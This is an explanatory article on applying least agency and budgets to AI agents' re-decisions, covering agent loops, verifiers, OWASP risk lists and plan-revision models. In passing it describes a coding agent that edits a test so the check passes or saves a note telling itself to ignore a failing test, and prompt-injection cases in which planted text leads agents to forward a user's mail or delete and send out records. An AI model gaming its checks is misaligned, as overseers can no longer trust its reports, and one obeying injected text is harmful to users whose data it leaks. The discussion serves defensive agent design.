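# Least agency and budgets on self-revision in AI agents

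## What an AI agent decides again while it works

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by taking actions and reading their results. An agent that repairs software, for example, opens files, changes lines of code, runs the program and reads the error messages until it reports back. Before each action, the model chooses what to do. Many of these choices repeat earlier ones. The model decides again whether to keep its plan, whether to redo earlier work, whether to continue at all, and sometimes whether to rewrite the notes and instructions that the agent follows.

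Designers decide how freely an agent may revisit its choices. Under the principle of least agency, an agent should get only the autonomy its task needs, where autonomy means how far the agent acts without a person's involvement. One way to apply this principle to recurring choices is to set a budget, which limits the steps, money or attempts the agent may use.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. To turn it into an agent, developers put ordinary software around it, commonly called the harness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) uses this term for the part of the agent that involves no machine learning. The harness gives the model a list of tools, which are named operations such as reading a file, searching a folder or running a command. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format (a tool call), and the harness carries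 it out.

The agent loop is the cycle in which the model reads its situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. In its plainest form it runs like this:

1. The harness starts a history, which at first holds only the task.
2. It sends the history and the list of tools to the model, and the model returns a response.
3. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the history and goes back to step 2.
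4. If the response contains no tool call, the harness hands it over as the final answer, and the loop ends.

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, fits the whole loop into only 18 lines of code for Ark, a small agent he built for teaching and research. The run ends in step 4 when the model stops requesting tool calls, and nothing in the loop checks whether the task is done.

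The model also retains nothing from one pass to the next, so the harness has to send the history again each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this affects Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The text sent to the model grows with every pass, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. Because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), the harness replaces the history with something shorter when it gets too long. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Late in a long run, the agent therefore bases its choices on a record that its own earlier choices have largely produced, and sometimes on a summary of that record.

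Developers define "turn" differently, which matters when someone wants to cap the number of turns. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a turn is one pass through the loop, but Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, however many passes that takes. "Step" is the safer word for a single pass.

### Workflow and agent

Much software that calls a language model, even several times, is not an agent in this sense. For example, a developer could write a script that runs a failing test, sends the error message and the relevant file to a model, applies the model's correction, runs the test again and emails the result to the team. The model writes the correction, but the developer decided beforehand that there would be exactly one and that a test run would follow it.

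Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if code written in advance fixes its path, and an agent if the model directs its own process and use of tools. An agent given the same tools and told only to make the test pass may read three files or thirty, and may run the test after every edit or only at the end. The distinction depends on who chooses the next step, not on whether steps repeat, since Anthropic also counts as a workflow an arrangement in which one model call writes something and another criticizes it, round after round.

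*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through systems that plan within a model their engineers wrote, to agents that make up and revise their course of action as they run. Foster concludes that engineers can inspect and test a fixed procedure before anyone uses it, but with an agent they can examine beforehand only what generates its course of action, because the course of action does not exist until the agent is at work.

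Programmers also use the word "loop" for the standing instructions that a person writes for an agent, which state what starts the agent, what its goal is, how to check the result, when to stop and where to keep notes. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) calls these instructions a loop specification. The agent loop is the agent's inner cycle, which runs whether or not anyone has written such a specification.

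### One failing test, four re-decisions

Programmers check their software with tests, small programs that run one part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Making a failing test pass is a routine job for a coding agent. Anthropic's account of the loop includes an easy case that takes four passes and never requires the agent to reconsider anything. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again, and sends a closing message once everything passes.

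In a harder case, a web application should log people out after thirty minutes, but the test for this fails because the application still accepts an older session. A developer tells a coding agent to make the test pass, then goes to lunch. The agent finds the function that compares a session's age with the limit. It plans to correct the comparison, run the test, and then run all the other tests in case the correction has broken something. It edits the function and runs the test, which still fails.

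The model decides what to do next. A re-decision is a choice that the agent makes again during a task, without a person. It can be about the agent's plan, its work, whether to continue, or the agent itself, and the failed test run can lead to any of these four. If the developer comes back early and tells the agent to try something else, that is not a re-decision, because a person made the choice.

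**Changing the plan.** The error message may suggest that the bug comes from a cache elsewhere in the application, which keeps old sessions alive, and not from the comparison. The agent can add a step to its plan to deal with the cache. It can also replace the whole plan and start rewriting how the application stores sessions, a far bigger job than the developer had in mind. In Codex, the model can change its plan with the `update_plan` tool, which replaces the current plan with a new one. In a simpler agent, the plan may be just a passage in the history, and the model changes it by writing a new passage.

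The agent may keep its plan but redo the patch, which is a set of changes to lines of code. It may rewrite the comparison a second time, then a third. It may do this even after the test passes, if the model rereads the code and judges it clumsy. Each rewrite replaces the old version, including any parts that were correct.

After each failure, the agent makes a continuation decision: keep working, stop, or hand the task to a person. This decision is easy to overlook because the loop has no separate step for it. Whenever the model requests another tool call, it has in effect chosen to continue, whether or not it considered the alternatives. An agent that stops may report either success or failure. An agent that hands over the task often does so by asking a question, and Bolin notes that a Codex run may end with a follow-up question for the user. The agent faces the same decision when it meets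 an obstacle, such as the harness refusing a tool call. According to Anthropic, Claude typically responds to a refusal by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed.

**Editing its own notes or instructions.** Suppose the agent concludes that the logout test fails at random, and writes itself a note to ignore it. Claude Code can keep notes like this. Anthropic describes an "auto memory" in which the agent records corrections, preferences and facts about the project as it works, and chooses what to keep. The feature is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine. At the start of every later conversation in that project, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory's index file, whichever is less. People normally write a separate file of standing instructions, but the agent will add to it when a user asks. If the note about the logout test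 is wrong, it will still be there next week when the same developer gives the agent another task.

Three of these decisions are self-revision, meaning they change the agent's plan, its output, or its own memory, instructions, code or weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets). The continuation decision only determines whether the agent will have further chances to make such changes. Self-modification is the narrower term for a change to the agent itself that outlasts the run in which the agent makes it, as with the note about the test. In Ark, Valente uses "memory" for the history of a single run, which vanishes when the run ends, so adding a line to it is not self-modification.

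### What "unbounded" means

An agent's re-decisions are unbounded when no outside rule limits how often it may choose again and it judges for itself when it is done. This is a common default. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude Code's loop, the maximum number of tool-using turns and the maximum cost both start at "No limit", and without limits the loop runs until the model finishes on its own. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary run stops when "Claude judges it has completed the task or needs additional context."

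Unbounded revision still ends when the money runs out or the developer interrupts it. Many harnesses also have built-in stopping conditions. Ark stops with an error after a set number of passes. SuperCoder, the coding agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), stops when the model makes no further tool call, when it has used all its allotted turns, or when thirty minutes have passed. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) stops after three consecutive failed attempts to recover from an error. Its harness also compares each tool call with the twenty most recent ones. If the same call keeps recurring, the harness warns the model and then pauses to ask the user.

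Such stops limit the run as a whole, but they can leave the agent quite free to revisit particular decisions. An agent capped at fifty steps can still spend forty of them rewriting one function, and a detector of identical calls will miss an agent that makes a slightly different edit each time.

Repetition matters even when each choice is reasonable, because small chances of error add up. If a task needs *N* steps and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then all of them are right with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that with *p* = 0.99, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps. Real steps are not independent, and an agent may catch a mistake and undo it, but it may also build on it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, so the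 result is internally consistent but wrong.

### Verifier, budget and hard limit

A verifier is whatever judges whether a piece of work is correct. For the coding agent, the obvious verifier is the test, but it could also be the developer reading the patch, a second model, or the same model reviewing what it has just written. Macedo ranks verifiers by rigour. Exact checks, such as whether a command finished without an error, come first, followed by rules that software can apply to a text. Next are results from real use, which are slow to arrive, and then a model's opinion. A person's approval comes last because Macedo regards it as supervision rather than an automatic check. The ranking concerns how far a loop can run unattended and does not imply that people judge worse than models.

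Even an exact verifier checks only what it measures. The logout test will pass whether the agent repairs the logout or edits the test.

A budget is a measured amount of a resource that an agent may use before it must stop or ask. Foster lists money, time, computation measured in tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), and risk, meaning the probability of an error that nobody can undo. He also counts human attention among the things an agent uses up. A budget can be as narrow as "at most three rewrites of the patch" or "one question to the developer". Foster separates budgets from the limits that operating systems place on ordinary programs, because a program runs into its limit and fails, whereas an agent can take its budget into account and choose an approach that uses less before the budget runs out.

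A hard limit is a limit that software outside the model enforces and that the agent cannot change. Whether a budget is also a hard limit depends on how it is enforced. If the developer writes "give up after three attempts" in the agent's instruction file, the model will probably comply, but Anthropic states that such instructions are "not a hard enforcement layer". For rules that must hold whatever the model decides, Anthropic points developers to settings that the harness enforces and to hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before every tool call. The three-attempt budget becomes a hard limit if the harness counts the attempts and ends the run after the third, and the agent cannot edit the counter.

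Permissions can be hard limits too. If the test is stored outside the application's source folder, a harness that lets the agent change files only in that folder prevents it from editing the test. The agent can still rewrite the logout function any number of times.

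## The principle of least agency

Least agency extends least privilege, an older rule of computer security. Under least privilege, a program or user holds only the permissions that the task needs, which limits the damage an error or a break-in can do. For example, a program that prints payslips needs permission to read the salary table but not to change it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, credits least privilege to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

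The payslip program uses its permissions only in the ways its programmers wrote down. An agent's model chooses its actions during the run, and an attacker can influence that choice by planting instructions in text the agent will read (prompt injection). Least agency therefore covers the agent's decisions as well as its permissions.

### From excessive agency to least agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, described the problem of excessive agency before it named the principle of least agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's list of ten risks for software built on language models, covers the damage an agent can do when its model goes wrong because of an attack, a badly written prompt or the model's own error. OWASP names three root causes: unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions,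 and too much freedom to act unchecked.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming mail. The developer chose a plugin that can also send messages, and an attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer has one remedy for each cause: switch to a plugin that only reads mail, connect to the mailbox with read-only access, or require the user to press "send" on every message. Any of these would stop the theft, but with the third, the agent could still draft any message.

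On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The project's leaders write in the launch post (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*) that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into agent security. The ten risks include hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login and access software, the document puts two design principles, least agency and strong observability, ahead of the risks. Strong observability means operators can see what their agents are doing.

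TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the new principle as granting agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". ThreatLocker, a security company, describes it as the discipline of "avoiding unnecessary autonomy", particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. This second definition also covers the decision whether to use an agent at all. On ThreatLocker's reading, a developer should prefer a workflow wherever one is enough.

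Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency has since risen from sixth to third on OWASP's list of risks for language-model software, in the 2026 edition. In OWASP's press release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, so Bargury has an interest in the matter. The ranking is also evidence about the problem, and offers little evidence of how well limits on autonomy fix it.

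### Permissions, outcomes and freedom to act

OWASP's remedies limit three things that a designer can adjust separately: an agent's permissions, the range of outcomes it can bring about, and its freedom to act without a person. Suppose the agent repairing the logout may write only to the application's source folder. If the company's server automatically publishes anything saved in that folder, the agent can change what customers see, although it has no permission on the server. The company can narrow this range of outcomes by turning off automatic publishing, without changing the agent's permissions. A developer who approves each edit before it takes effect limits only the agent's freedom to act alone.

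Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, combine permissions and outcomes in one measure, agency, which they define as what the agent can perceive and affect. They measure autonomy separately. Agency depends on the task, because a new tool increases it only if the agent can then accomplish something it could not before. For example, a second tool for reading the same files adds a permission but does not increase agency.

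Both measures have five levels. Safin and Balta adapted the autonomy levels from earlier work by Feng and colleagues and added their own agency levels. An agent can have any level of autonomy with any level of agency, so the two entries in the same table row do not correspond to each other.

| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: commands each sub-task | Reason and write from the text it receives |
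| 2 | Collaborator: works back and forth with the agent | Use safe local tools, with no access to outside systems |
| 3 | Consultant: confirms the direction when the agent pauses | Read outside sources |
| 4 | Approver: signs off consequential actions | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo |
| 5 | Observer: monitors and can intervene | Make outside changes that are costly to undo |

While the developer is at lunch, the logout agent works at autonomy level 5, with less supervision than that level assumes because nobody is monitoring it. Its agency level depends on its tools. It stays at level 2 in a sealed copy of the project with no network access, reaches level 4 if it can submit its patch to the team's shared code as a draft that others may discard, and reaches level 5 if it can alter the live database. A tool that runs any command the model writes can take an agent to level 5 without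 anyone intending it. OWASP advises developers to replace such open-ended tools with narrow ones where possible.

Approval does not lower the agency level, because Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action. A payment is just as hard to reverse with a manager's approval as without it.

Safin and Balta argue that agency and autonomy constrain each other. People catch fewer errors when they check less, so high autonomy is workable only when agency is small enough for the model to handle by itself. Their six tactics for designers include the checkpoint (a fixed pause for review), escalation (a pause that the agent starts when it is unsure) and write staging (a draft layer between the agent and the official record). In one of their examples, an agent sorts documents for a public body and emails each to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert approve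 every email, but as the classifier became more accurate, they left this checkpoint out and sent the expert only low-confidence items. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement.

Because of this trade-off, a task can have more than one minimum. The logout agent could publish its own repair once the developer approves it (agency 5, autonomy 4), or prepare a draft unattended (agency 4, autonomy 5). Neither arrangement is lower on both measures, so least agency by itself doesn't determine which to use. The levels also don't account for repetition, since an agent at any level may rewrite the logout function once or forty times.

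### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

When a company runs many agents, permissions that look harmless individually may be dangerous in combination. Parisel proposes a way to calculate this. He calls his criterion "least autonomy", but he measures the reach of combined permissions, which is closer to what Safin and Balta call agency.

He begins with a distance between actions. The company draws a tree of everything its agents can touch, with the whole company at the top (depth 0), then divisions, departments and teams, and finally single files, queues and keys. For two actions on different resources, let *D* be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. Their distance is

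*d* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

where *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources (the more sensitive of the two counts). Two actions with nothing in common but the company are at least 1/2 apart, and each further level that they share divides the distance by four. Because *F* can at most double a distance, sensitivity never outweighs a level of the tree.

The next step is the influence graph, which has an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. First, U must be able to write something that V can read, or the two must be able to message each other, which Parisel counts as influence in both directions. Second, the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read must be at least a threshold *θ*, which the company chooses. For agents that message each other, the distance calculation covers all their actions. An agent's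 "effective autonomy" is everything that it or any agent it can reach along the arrows can do.

The collusion test searches this graph for risky pairs of agents. A pair fails if one agent can approve the other's access and either agent influences the other. It also fails if influence links areas that the company has decided to keep apart. The test covers what a compromised or badly organized pair could do, so a pair can fail even if neither agent intends to collude.

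A system satisfies least autonomy when no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a budget *τ*, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and no pair fails the collusion test.

Parisel's worked example includes a requesting agent and a deciding agent. The requesting agent writes a market-risk report and puts evidence into a review queue. The deciding agent reads that queue and the engineering department's deployment policy, then writes decisions that unlock a release for the requesting agent. Parisel sets *θ* at 0.21875 and *τ* at 0.5. The calculation runs as follows:

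1. The agents meet in both directions, because each reads a queue that the other writes.
2. From the requesting to the deciding agent, the greatest distance is between the market-risk report, which belongs to Finance, and the deployment policy, which belongs to Engineering. Both departments are part of Operations, at depth 1. With *F* = 1.75 the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which just reaches the threshold, so there is an arrow.
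3. In the other direction, the decision queue and the release belong to the same Finance team, at depth 3. The distance is 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.014, so there is no arrow.
4. Both agents stay well inside the budget of 0.5.
5. The pair fails the collusion test, because the requesting agent influences the agent that rules on its request.

Someone who reviewed the permissions one at a time could easily have approved them all.

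To apply the theory, a company builds the tree, catalogues possible actions and labels resources by sensitivity. It records what each approval unlocks, which areas must stay apart, which agents can communicate and which influence it allows. After setting *θ* and *τ*, it computes the meetings and distances, draws the graph and runs the three checks, revising permissions or workflows where a check fails. It repeats the last three steps whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change.

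Parisel tests the theory only on an invented company and leaves to future work how to choose *θ* and *τ* and how many of the warnings are useful. The model also ignores time and the order of actions. It offers little for a single coding agent. Without a second agent there are no arrows, only the budget *τ*. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero because both actions concern the same resource, and so is the distance between the first and fortieth rewrites of the logout function. The function and its test are close together in the tree, so letting an agent edit the test as well as the function hardly adds to its score.

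### Removing one decision at a time

A simpler test works for a single agent. NHIMG's *AI agent identity abuse exposes the limits of least privilege* recommends reducing an agent's permissions in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of its environment) and checking whether it can still do its job. If it can, the original permissions were too broad. A designer can test an agent's decision rights, the choices it may make on its own, in the same way. The designer lists them all, withdraws one, runs the task again, and restores that right only if the task fails.

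Take the logout case, and suppose the real cause is the cache that keeps old sessions alive.

| Decision right | What happens without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which files to read | The agent never finds the cache | Keep |
| Edit the application's source | The agent cannot repair anything | Keep |
| Edit the test | The agent can still repair the logout | Remove |
| Run any command | A single command that runs the tests is enough | Narrow |
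| Add a step to the plan | The agent corrects the comparison and leaves the cache alone | Keep |
| Redesign how the application stores sessions | Correcting the cache is enough | Remove |
| Rewrite the patch while the test fails | A wrong first attempt ends the run | Keep, with a limit |
| Rewrite the patch after all tests pass | The repair is already complete | Remove |
| Write notes for later runs | The repair does not depend on them | Remove |
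| Publish the application | The developer can publish it after lunch | Remove |

Whether a permission looks worth granting depends on what counts as failure. If success means only that the test passes, permission to edit the test looks valuable because it raises the success rate. The designer therefore needs a verifier that the agent cannot modify.

The order of removal matters too. Suppose the agent could fix the cache problem by editing either the source code or a settings file. The designer can remove either right as long as the agent keeps the other, so the agent ends up with whichever right the designer doesn't try to remove first. The procedure ends when no more rights can be removed, but there may be several possible final sets, and some are safer than others. It therefore makes sense to start with the rights that could allow the most harm.

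One successful run proves little about which rights an agent needs, since the same model may act differently next time and the next task may need other rights. If one task in twenty needs a certain right, a trial of ten tasks has about a 60 percent chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of including no such task. The designer would have to try 59 tasks to bring that chance below 5 percent.

### Objections

Minimum agency has no meaning until someone defines the task. The removal test can find the minimum for "make logout work after thirty minutes" but not for "improve the login system", where no result clearly counts as failure and the designer could therefore withdraw every right. Least privilege has the same weakness. A developer can often address it by splitting a vague assignment into pieces that a verifier can check. Where that is impossible, the objection holds, and the designer has to limit the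 possible harm instead, for example by allowing only changes that are easy to undo.

A need may also appear only in the middle of the task, like the cache that nobody mentioned when the developer handed over the logout test. The usual solution is to let the agent ask for what it lacks, or to have software adjust its permissions during the run (elastic least privilege). But asking may stall the run until the developer returns, and Safin and Balta warn that too many requests, or vague ones, erode users' trust. Asking also works only if the agent detects that it has reached its limits.

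A sceptic might add that limits on permissions already prevent excessive agency. Google's advice to Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, relies mainly on least privilege, with human approval for high-impact operations. Only one of the eight measures OWASP lists for preventing excessive agency calls for human approval.

Permissions prevent a great deal, but they cannot separate good uses of a permission from bad ones. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and sends the summary and the affected data to an outside address. The agent had permission for every step. A rule against outside addresses would have stopped it from sending the data, but if the job includes deleting records, permissions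 cannot determine which ones are old. Permissions also do not limit how often an agent repeats an action. Rate limits do, and OWASP recommends them, though only as a way to reduce damage.

### The case for wide discretion

The removal test would work best on the tasks that least need an agent. People use agents for work whose steps nobody can list in advance. If a designer knows exactly which decisions a task requires, there is much less reason to use an agent, and a script may do the job more cheaply.

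Applying the principle may also remove discretion the agent needs. Solving a hard problem often takes an unusual step, such as reading a log from another part of the system or abandoning a plan that has already taken hours. Trials rarely include such cases, so a designer who removes whatever went unused could leave the agent unable to handle them, with little change in its average results.

When an agent isn't allowed to make a decision, a person or a fixed rule must make it instead, and neither will necessarily decide better. A developer who must approve forty small steps will probably stop reading them. Sotiropoulos lists misplaced trust among the ten risks for agents. In his example, a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because an AI assistant claims to have verified the policy requirements.

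As models improve, the minimum agency designers set for last year's model may also hold back this year's. Safin and Balta accept that a task which needs a person's approval under a weaker model may run unattended under a stronger one. They add that an agent constrained too tightly offers "negligible practical benefit". Supporters of wide discretion can instead propose making actions easy to undo and then letting the agent choose freely. If the logout agent works on its own copy of the code, with every version saved, a poor plan or a pointless rewrite wastes time and tokens but does no lasting damage.

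This argument is convincing for decisions about how to do the work, provided that the effects are easy to undo and an independent verifier judges the result. A designer can leave such choices to the agent and cap only the resources they use. The argument is much weaker for publishing the application, editing the test or leaving a note that later runs will follow, because these actions can do harm that outlasts the run or disable the check that would have revealed it. The logout repair requires none of them. For such actions, the older security tradition is the better guide. Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the Orchideas Framework* recommends refusal as the default at the boundaries of an agent's autonomy, so that whoever wants to grant a right has to justify it. Neither Parisel nor Safin and Balta measured how much performance an agent loses under such limits,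 which would require an experiment.

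## Changing the plan: when to repair, replan or give up

The agent repairing the logout needs the right to add a step to its plan, because its initial plan overlooks the cache. It also has to decide when to use that right. It could review the plan after every tool result, but most reviews would change nothing, and each would use tokens and time. Or it could follow the plan to the last step and only then discover that the comparison wasn't the problem. Philosophers and AI researchers were studying when to reconsider a plan decades before language models could act as agents.

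### Why a plan should mostly stay closed

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Its argument starts from the limits on human reasoning. Someone who has decided to take the morning train to a meeting can stop comparing trains with buses and think about when to leave home. If she kept comparing them on the way, the decision would have saved her no reasoning. Plans also help people coordinate, since her colleagues can book a room for ten o'clock because they expect her to be on that train. She loses both benefits if she reopens the plan too readily.

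*Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) extended the argument to artificial agents. In the architecture it sketches, a major role of an agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent must do. For example, while the logout agent has a plan to correct the comparison, it doesn't need to consider each time it opens a file whether the login system needs a new design.

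But trains get cancelled, and an agent that never reconsiders will keep working on a plan that can no longer succeed. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared degrees of commitment in a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear while an agent travels to them to score points. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent.

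The bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, because the cautious ones spent time on reviews that didn't change their plans. The cautious agents tended to do better in fast-changing worlds, because they noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had opened, while the bold agents carried on towards their old targets. Performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

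How often an agent should review its plan therefore depends on the task. When a coding agent has its own copy of a project, little changes except through its own edits, so it can review its plan less often. Some designers go further and fix the whole plan before execution. An agent that books travel or manages a live website has to check more often.

### When thinking again is worth it

*Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) gives a general rule that an agent should keep deliberating only while the expected gain outweighs the time and computation used. The gain is the expected value of the action the agent would choose after deliberating, minus the value of the action it would take now. If more deliberation leaves the choice unchanged, the gain is zero.

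Suppose the logout agent takes two minutes to review its plan. Before the first test run, the review has perhaps a 10 percent chance of finding a plan that saves 15 minutes. The expected gain is 1.5 minutes, less than the review takes, so the agent should carry on. Once the test has failed, the chance may be 40 percent. The expected gain is then 6 minutes, so the review is worth doing.

Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge applied this rule to plans in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). By their standard, an ideal agent deliberates exactly when doing so will change its intentions. No real agent can meet this standard, because it would have to know the outcome of its deliberation in advance. Schut and Wooldridge's agents estimate the value of reconsidering as they run, so the designer does not have to fix their boldness beforehand.

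The estimate takes computation too, so making it carefully uses up part of what the agent could save by not reconsidering. People mostly avoid this problem through habit. An agent's designer can avoid it by adding a trigger to the harness that takes little computation, which might open the plan for review only after a failed test, a refused tool call or a new message from the user. This also gives the agent less autonomy than Schut and Wooldridge's approach, since the model no longer decides when to reconsider. However, the agent will miss any opportunity that doesn't set off a trigger.

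### Three options and their payoffs

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) covers the choice an agent faces after something breaks its plan, such as a cancelled flight or a tool that starts rejecting requests. The agent can repair the plan, keeping whatever still works; replan from scratch; or abandon the goal, which in Tewari's model includes escalating to a person. For the logout agent, repair would mean adding a step for the cache, replanning might lead to a redesign of session storage, and abandoning would mean leaving the problem for the developer.

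Each option has a payoff:

- Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) − *σ* × (changes that repair makes to the plan)
- Replan: *V* − *c*<sub>P</sub> − *σ* × (changes that replanning makes to the plan)
- Abandon: *W*

*V* is the value of completing the best plan still available after the disruption, and *W* is the value of giving up or handing over. The depth of the damage, *d*, runs from 0 to 1. A repaired plan may be worse than the best available one, by an amount Δ(*d*). Working out a repair costs *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*), and working out a new plan costs *c*<sub>P</sub>.

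The remaining symbol, *σ*, is the stability price, Tewari's penalty for changing a plan that others rely on. It applies to each action that appears in only the old plan or only the new one. The penalty represents the burden on other people and agents, for example when a developer has to read and approve the plan again or another agent has arranged its work around the old one.

Tewari calculates depth by counting every broken action and every action that depends on it, directly or through others, then dividing by the number of actions remaining. If ten remaining steps form a single chain and the third fails, eight are affected and the depth is 0.8. If they form two separate chains of five and the third step of one fails, three are affected and the depth is 0.3. These figures are upper limits because a substitute may do the broken action's job, as when a replacement flight lands at the same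 time and leaves the rest of the trip intact.

If one action in a plan fails at random, the expected number of actions affected is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions and *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. A chain of 30 actions has 435 such pairs, so a failure affects 15.5 actions on average. Three separate chains of ten have 135 pairs, so a failure affects 5.5 on average. A planner that avoids needless dependencies therefore makes later repairs smaller.

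The payoff from repair falls as the damage gets deeper, while the payoff from a new plan is the same at any depth, so the two cross at most once. The agent should repair when the damage is shallower than the crossing point and replan when it is deeper. If a new plan is worth less than *W*, the agent should never replan, and should repair until handing over becomes the better choice.

### A worked example

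For his diagrams Tewari uses a plan of 30 actions in which *V* is 40, a new plan costs 3 to produce and replanning makes 24 changes. A repair costs 6*d*<sup>1.2</sup> to work out, loses 8*d*<sup>1.5</sup> in quality and makes 7.5*d* changes. The threshold is the depth at which repair and replanning pay the same:

6*d*<sup>1.2</sup> + 8*d*<sup>1.5</sup> = 3 + *σ*(24 − 7.5*d*)

The left side is the computation a repair takes and the quality it loses. The right side is the cost of a new plan and the penalty for the additional changes it makes.

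With no stability penalty, the right side is 3, and the left side reaches 3 at a depth of about 0.32 (1.54 + 1.46). With a penalty of 0.25, the right side becomes 9 − 1.875*d*, and both sides equal about 7.78 at a depth of 0.65. The agent therefore repairs damage about twice as deep before it starts again.

The payoffs at a depth of 0.5 show how the price reverses the choice. *W* is 30 here.

| Option | No stability price | Stability price of 0.25 |
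|---|---|---|
| Repair | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| Replan | 37.0 | 31.0 |
| Abandon | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Any penalty above about 0.12 makes repair the better option at this depth. At a penalty of 0.3, a new plan is worth 29.8, less than handing the task to a person. The agent then repairs up to a depth of about 0.69 and hands the task over beyond that.

Suppose the 30 actions form one chain. With no penalty for replanning, the agent replans if one of the first 21 actions breaks, and with a penalty of 0.25 it replans only if one of the first 11 does. If the actions form three separate chains of ten, a single failure can affect at most a third of the plan. The agent then replans without the penalty only when the first action of a chain breaks, and with the penalty it never replans.

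Language models have made new plans easy to produce. In Tewari's model, when planning takes no effort and there is no stability price, the threshold for replanning falls to zero and the agent writes a new plan at every disturbance. With a stability price of 0.25, the threshold in the example falls only to about 0.48. Once planning takes no effort, the stability price is the agent's only reason in the model to keep a damaged plan, though if small repairs also take no effort and lose no quality, the agent may as well patch small damage.

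The result depends on somebody relying on the plan. If the logout agent works alone on its own copy of the code and nobody reads its plan until it reports back, the penalty for changing the plan should be close to zero, and constant replanning may do no harm. Too high a penalty can make the agent reject a better plan. In the table, the agent with a penalty of 0.25 passes up a new plan that is 2.4 points better before the penalty is applied. This makes sense only if the changes would have harmed other people by at least as much.

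A penalty on revising a plan favours repair over replanning only if it grows with the number of changes. A fixed penalty, such as requiring one approval however much has changed, applies equally to both. It makes the agent less likely to revise the plan at all, but doesn't affect the choice between repair and replanning.

The agent may not know how deep the damage is, and finding out also takes resources. Suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, with no stability penalty. Without a diagnosis, the agent's best choice is to replan, for a payoff of 37. If it knew the depth, it would repair the shallow damage and replan after the deep damage, for an average payoff of 38.2. A diagnosis is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by less than about 1.2. If the possible depths were 0.4 and 0.9, the agent would replan in either case, so a diagnosis would be worth nothing. "Always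 replan" is therefore a sensible rule where damage is reliably deep.

### Repeated disruptions and patch debt

Over a long task, a plan usually goes out of date gradually, through many small disturbances. Tewari extends the model to cover this. In each period, the agent incurs a penalty for the mismatch between its plan and the world, and another disturbance may increase the mismatch. The agent can continue with its plan, repair it, replan or give up.

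If every revision carries a fixed penalty, the agent should tolerate small mismatches. It then keeps following a plan it would not choose if it were starting fresh. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis, after the economists' term for putting off a change because of the cost of adjusting.

A two-period version shows why. Let *κ* be the cost of a revision, *θ* the cost per period of the current mismatch, and *p* the probability of a new disturbance before the second period. An agent that leaves the plan alone incurs *θ* now, and again in the second period only if no new disturbance arrives, since a new one would spoil a revised plan just as much. It should therefore wait if *θ* is at most *κ*/(2 − *p*). With a revision cost of 3, the agent should tolerate a mismatch of up to 1.5 per period when *p* is 0, and up to 2 when *p* is one half.

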